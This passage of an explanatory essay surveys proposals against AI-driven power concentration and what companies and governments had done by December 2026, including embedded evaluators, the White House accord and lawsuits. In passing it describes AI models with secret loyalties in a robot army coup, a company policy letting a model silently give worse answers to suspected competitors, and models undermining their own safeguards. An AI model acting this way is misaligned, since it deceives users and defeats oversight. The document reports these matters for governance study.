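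Using more suppliers does not remove the danger. If each supplier's model has a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of a secret loyalty, an army with one supplier has a 5 per cent chance that all its robots are disloyal. With three suppliers, and loyalties that arise independently, that chance falls to about 0.01 per cent, but the chance that at least one group is disloyal rises to 14 per cent. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, so adding suppliers is worthwhile only if the loyal robots would fight the disloyal ones.

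Sharing access to the best AI also prevents a small group from monopolizing it, but wide sharing could arm terrorists. Davidson and colleagues would therefore treat each ability differently. Several government bodies would oversee military AI. Defenders of critical systems would get hacking abilities first, while employees and auditors would have access to the AI that does AI research. Strategic advice would usually be available to everyone. If that were too dangerous, representatives of all political parties would still get it, so that a president's opponents had advice as good as the president's.

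These checks mainly reduce the danger of concentrated power, but audits can also detect models that pursue aims nobody gave them. Many of the checks take time, so a company in a close race has a reason to neglect them. Davidson and colleagues also concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the checks before seizing power. They hope that leaders will agree to restraints now, while they don't know who will be powerful later, and that many leaders will never consider a coup if they have no obvious opportunity.

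### Making attacks less damaging

A society that could survive more attacks would need less control over the technology behind them. Buterin introduced d/acc, or defensive acceleration, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defenders, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, secure software and tools for checking claims. He also wants these defences to be decentralised, so that people can use them without obeying a central authority. A mask, for instance, protects its wearer from a virus without a government having to track the wearer's movements.

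Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also prefer resilience to restricting access. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that limits on who can have powerful AI would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power in a few companies, and would leave society exposed if those companies failed. They would instead place many defences where the harm could occur. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email cannot determine whether it will go to a customer or a fraud victim, but an email service can check the message for signs of fraud when it arrives.

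Their case partly depends on their expectation that AI will take decades to transform society, as electricity did. Slow change would give banks and hospitals time to prepare. If AI research sped up suddenly, some defences might arrive too late, though better backups and more secure software would still be worth having.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a related argument in *In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI* (2025). She uses the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, which relies on open-ended experiment under general rules, and stasis, which relies on central control to keep change within a plan. Toner takes the risks of advanced AI seriously but worries that many safety proposals push society towards stasis, for instance by limiting who may develop AI and monitoring everyone else. She does not have a complete dynamist alternative.

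In another essay, Toner suggests making better use of what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it spreads to many people. If open-weight models continue to trail the leading models by as much as they have recently, the buffer would last only a few months. That would be enough time for defenders to fix many programs, but hardly enough to install new ventilation in every school.

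Some attacks may also continue to take fewer resources than the defences against them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that extra effort on both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 faults, and an attacker and a defender each independently find 10 per cent of them. On average, the attacker will know of 9 that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds half, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 per cent and to about one if each finds 99 per cent.

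This is encouraging for software, because a program has a limited number of faults and a company can release fixes quickly. But many hospitals and factories run old software that nobody updates. Nuclear weapons are a worse case, because reliably stopping a missile costs more than building another one. Clean air would help against many new viruses before a vaccine was ready, but people would have to pay for it before an attack.

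Defence and resilience mainly reduce harm from misuse and accidents. They can also protect people from a government, as encrypted messaging does, but would probably not stop a ruler with a loyal robot army. Where attack still takes far fewer resources than defence, governments would need to control a scarce ingredient or a few large sites. Better defences would leave them with fewer technologies to control.

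### Open models and a public research commons

Konwinski proposes a research commons where independent researchers could work on the most advanced AI, with contributions from universities, governments, charities and companies. He accepts that it would have less money than the largest companies, but thinks this could push its researchers towards methods those companies overlook. More people could also look for mistakes in an AI system without joining the company that made it.

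Konwinski's main example of the present danger is a policy that Anthropic adopted in 2026 and dropped that year after researchers complained. Under the policy, Anthropic's model could silently give worse answers to people who appeared to be using it to train a competitor. Konwinski objects that one company had assumed the right to decide.

He compares the commons to the open rules that let anyone build on the internet without permission. Those rules helped many new companies start, but a few of them, such as Google and Meta, later dominated search and social networks. Power can therefore still concentrate on an open foundation. The comparison is also incomplete because publishing a model's parameters might give someone a dangerous system, a risk that publishing the rules for a web page doesn't carry.

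In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) doubt that open models would spread power by themselves, because closed models may stay better and people without capital may be unable to profit from open ones. They propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to bargain over the data that AI companies need. These organisations could withhold data or demand payment, safety reports and limits on how the data is used.

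Collective bargaining over data works only if AI companies need the data that members can withhold. The companies have already collected a great deal of data, may scrape more without asking, and may learn to do without new human writing. Vincent and colleagues therefore also want technical barriers to scraping and changes to competition law, which might otherwise treat the bargaining groups as cartels. High data prices could also favor large companies, which could afford them more easily than small ones.

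A research commons could let scientists study powerful models on its own computers instead of publishing them. This would make it possible to keep control of the models, but it would also let the commons' managers turn people away. Releasing the parameters would remove that power, but then no one could add a missing safeguard to every copy. A sensible compromise would be to share models widely when people can defend against their likely misuse, and give many independent researchers supervised access to the rest. Someone would still have to decide which models were too dangerous to share widely, so the managers should include people with different interests and publish the reasons for their decisions.

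### What companies and governments had done by December 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate their pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic promised to start with the evaluators regardless of what other companies did, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Employees of AI companies also appealed in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter cannot bind their employers, but companies have some reason to listen while they need the people who signed it.

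In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, employee-like access. Six METR staff received office space, company computers and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can remove details in narrow categories, such as customer data and some information about how its models work. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

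Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared METR's employee-level access to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only publish what it finds and has access because Anthropic invited it.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will examine its work, each with a limited task: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an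 Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.

Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

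Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that the programme exists but says it does not meet the September pledge. He quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm. This protection is useful, but it may not help if employees are afraid to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

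There are also few evaluators, and METR works with both companies. The same report quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay for the evaluators' work. Evaluators paid by AI companies may fear losing a customer, while government funding may give officials influence over what the evaluators examine.

None of this has clearly slowed development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. This suggests that one company will slow down very little without an agreement that covers its rivals, though it does not break Anthropic's promise about evaluators.

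The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies but requires less of them. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no law, common auditor or standard test. The companies are to develop standards together, and Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the text allows for later legislation.

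Its first deadlines had not yet passed in early December. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" for their board committees to meet by then. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, 120 days after the president announced it on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

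Some American states rely less on promises. Illinois has an AI audit law. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a pledge when competition increases, though Congress could override state laws. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has not yet tested that claim, but a judge can demand documents and impose penalties, which neither METR nor the accord's auditors can do.

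These measures apply mainly to American companies, so they do not resolve the race with China. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the United States also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a slowdown that each side could trust would need inspections like those Shavit and Baker describe, because talks between officials do not let either country count the other's chips.
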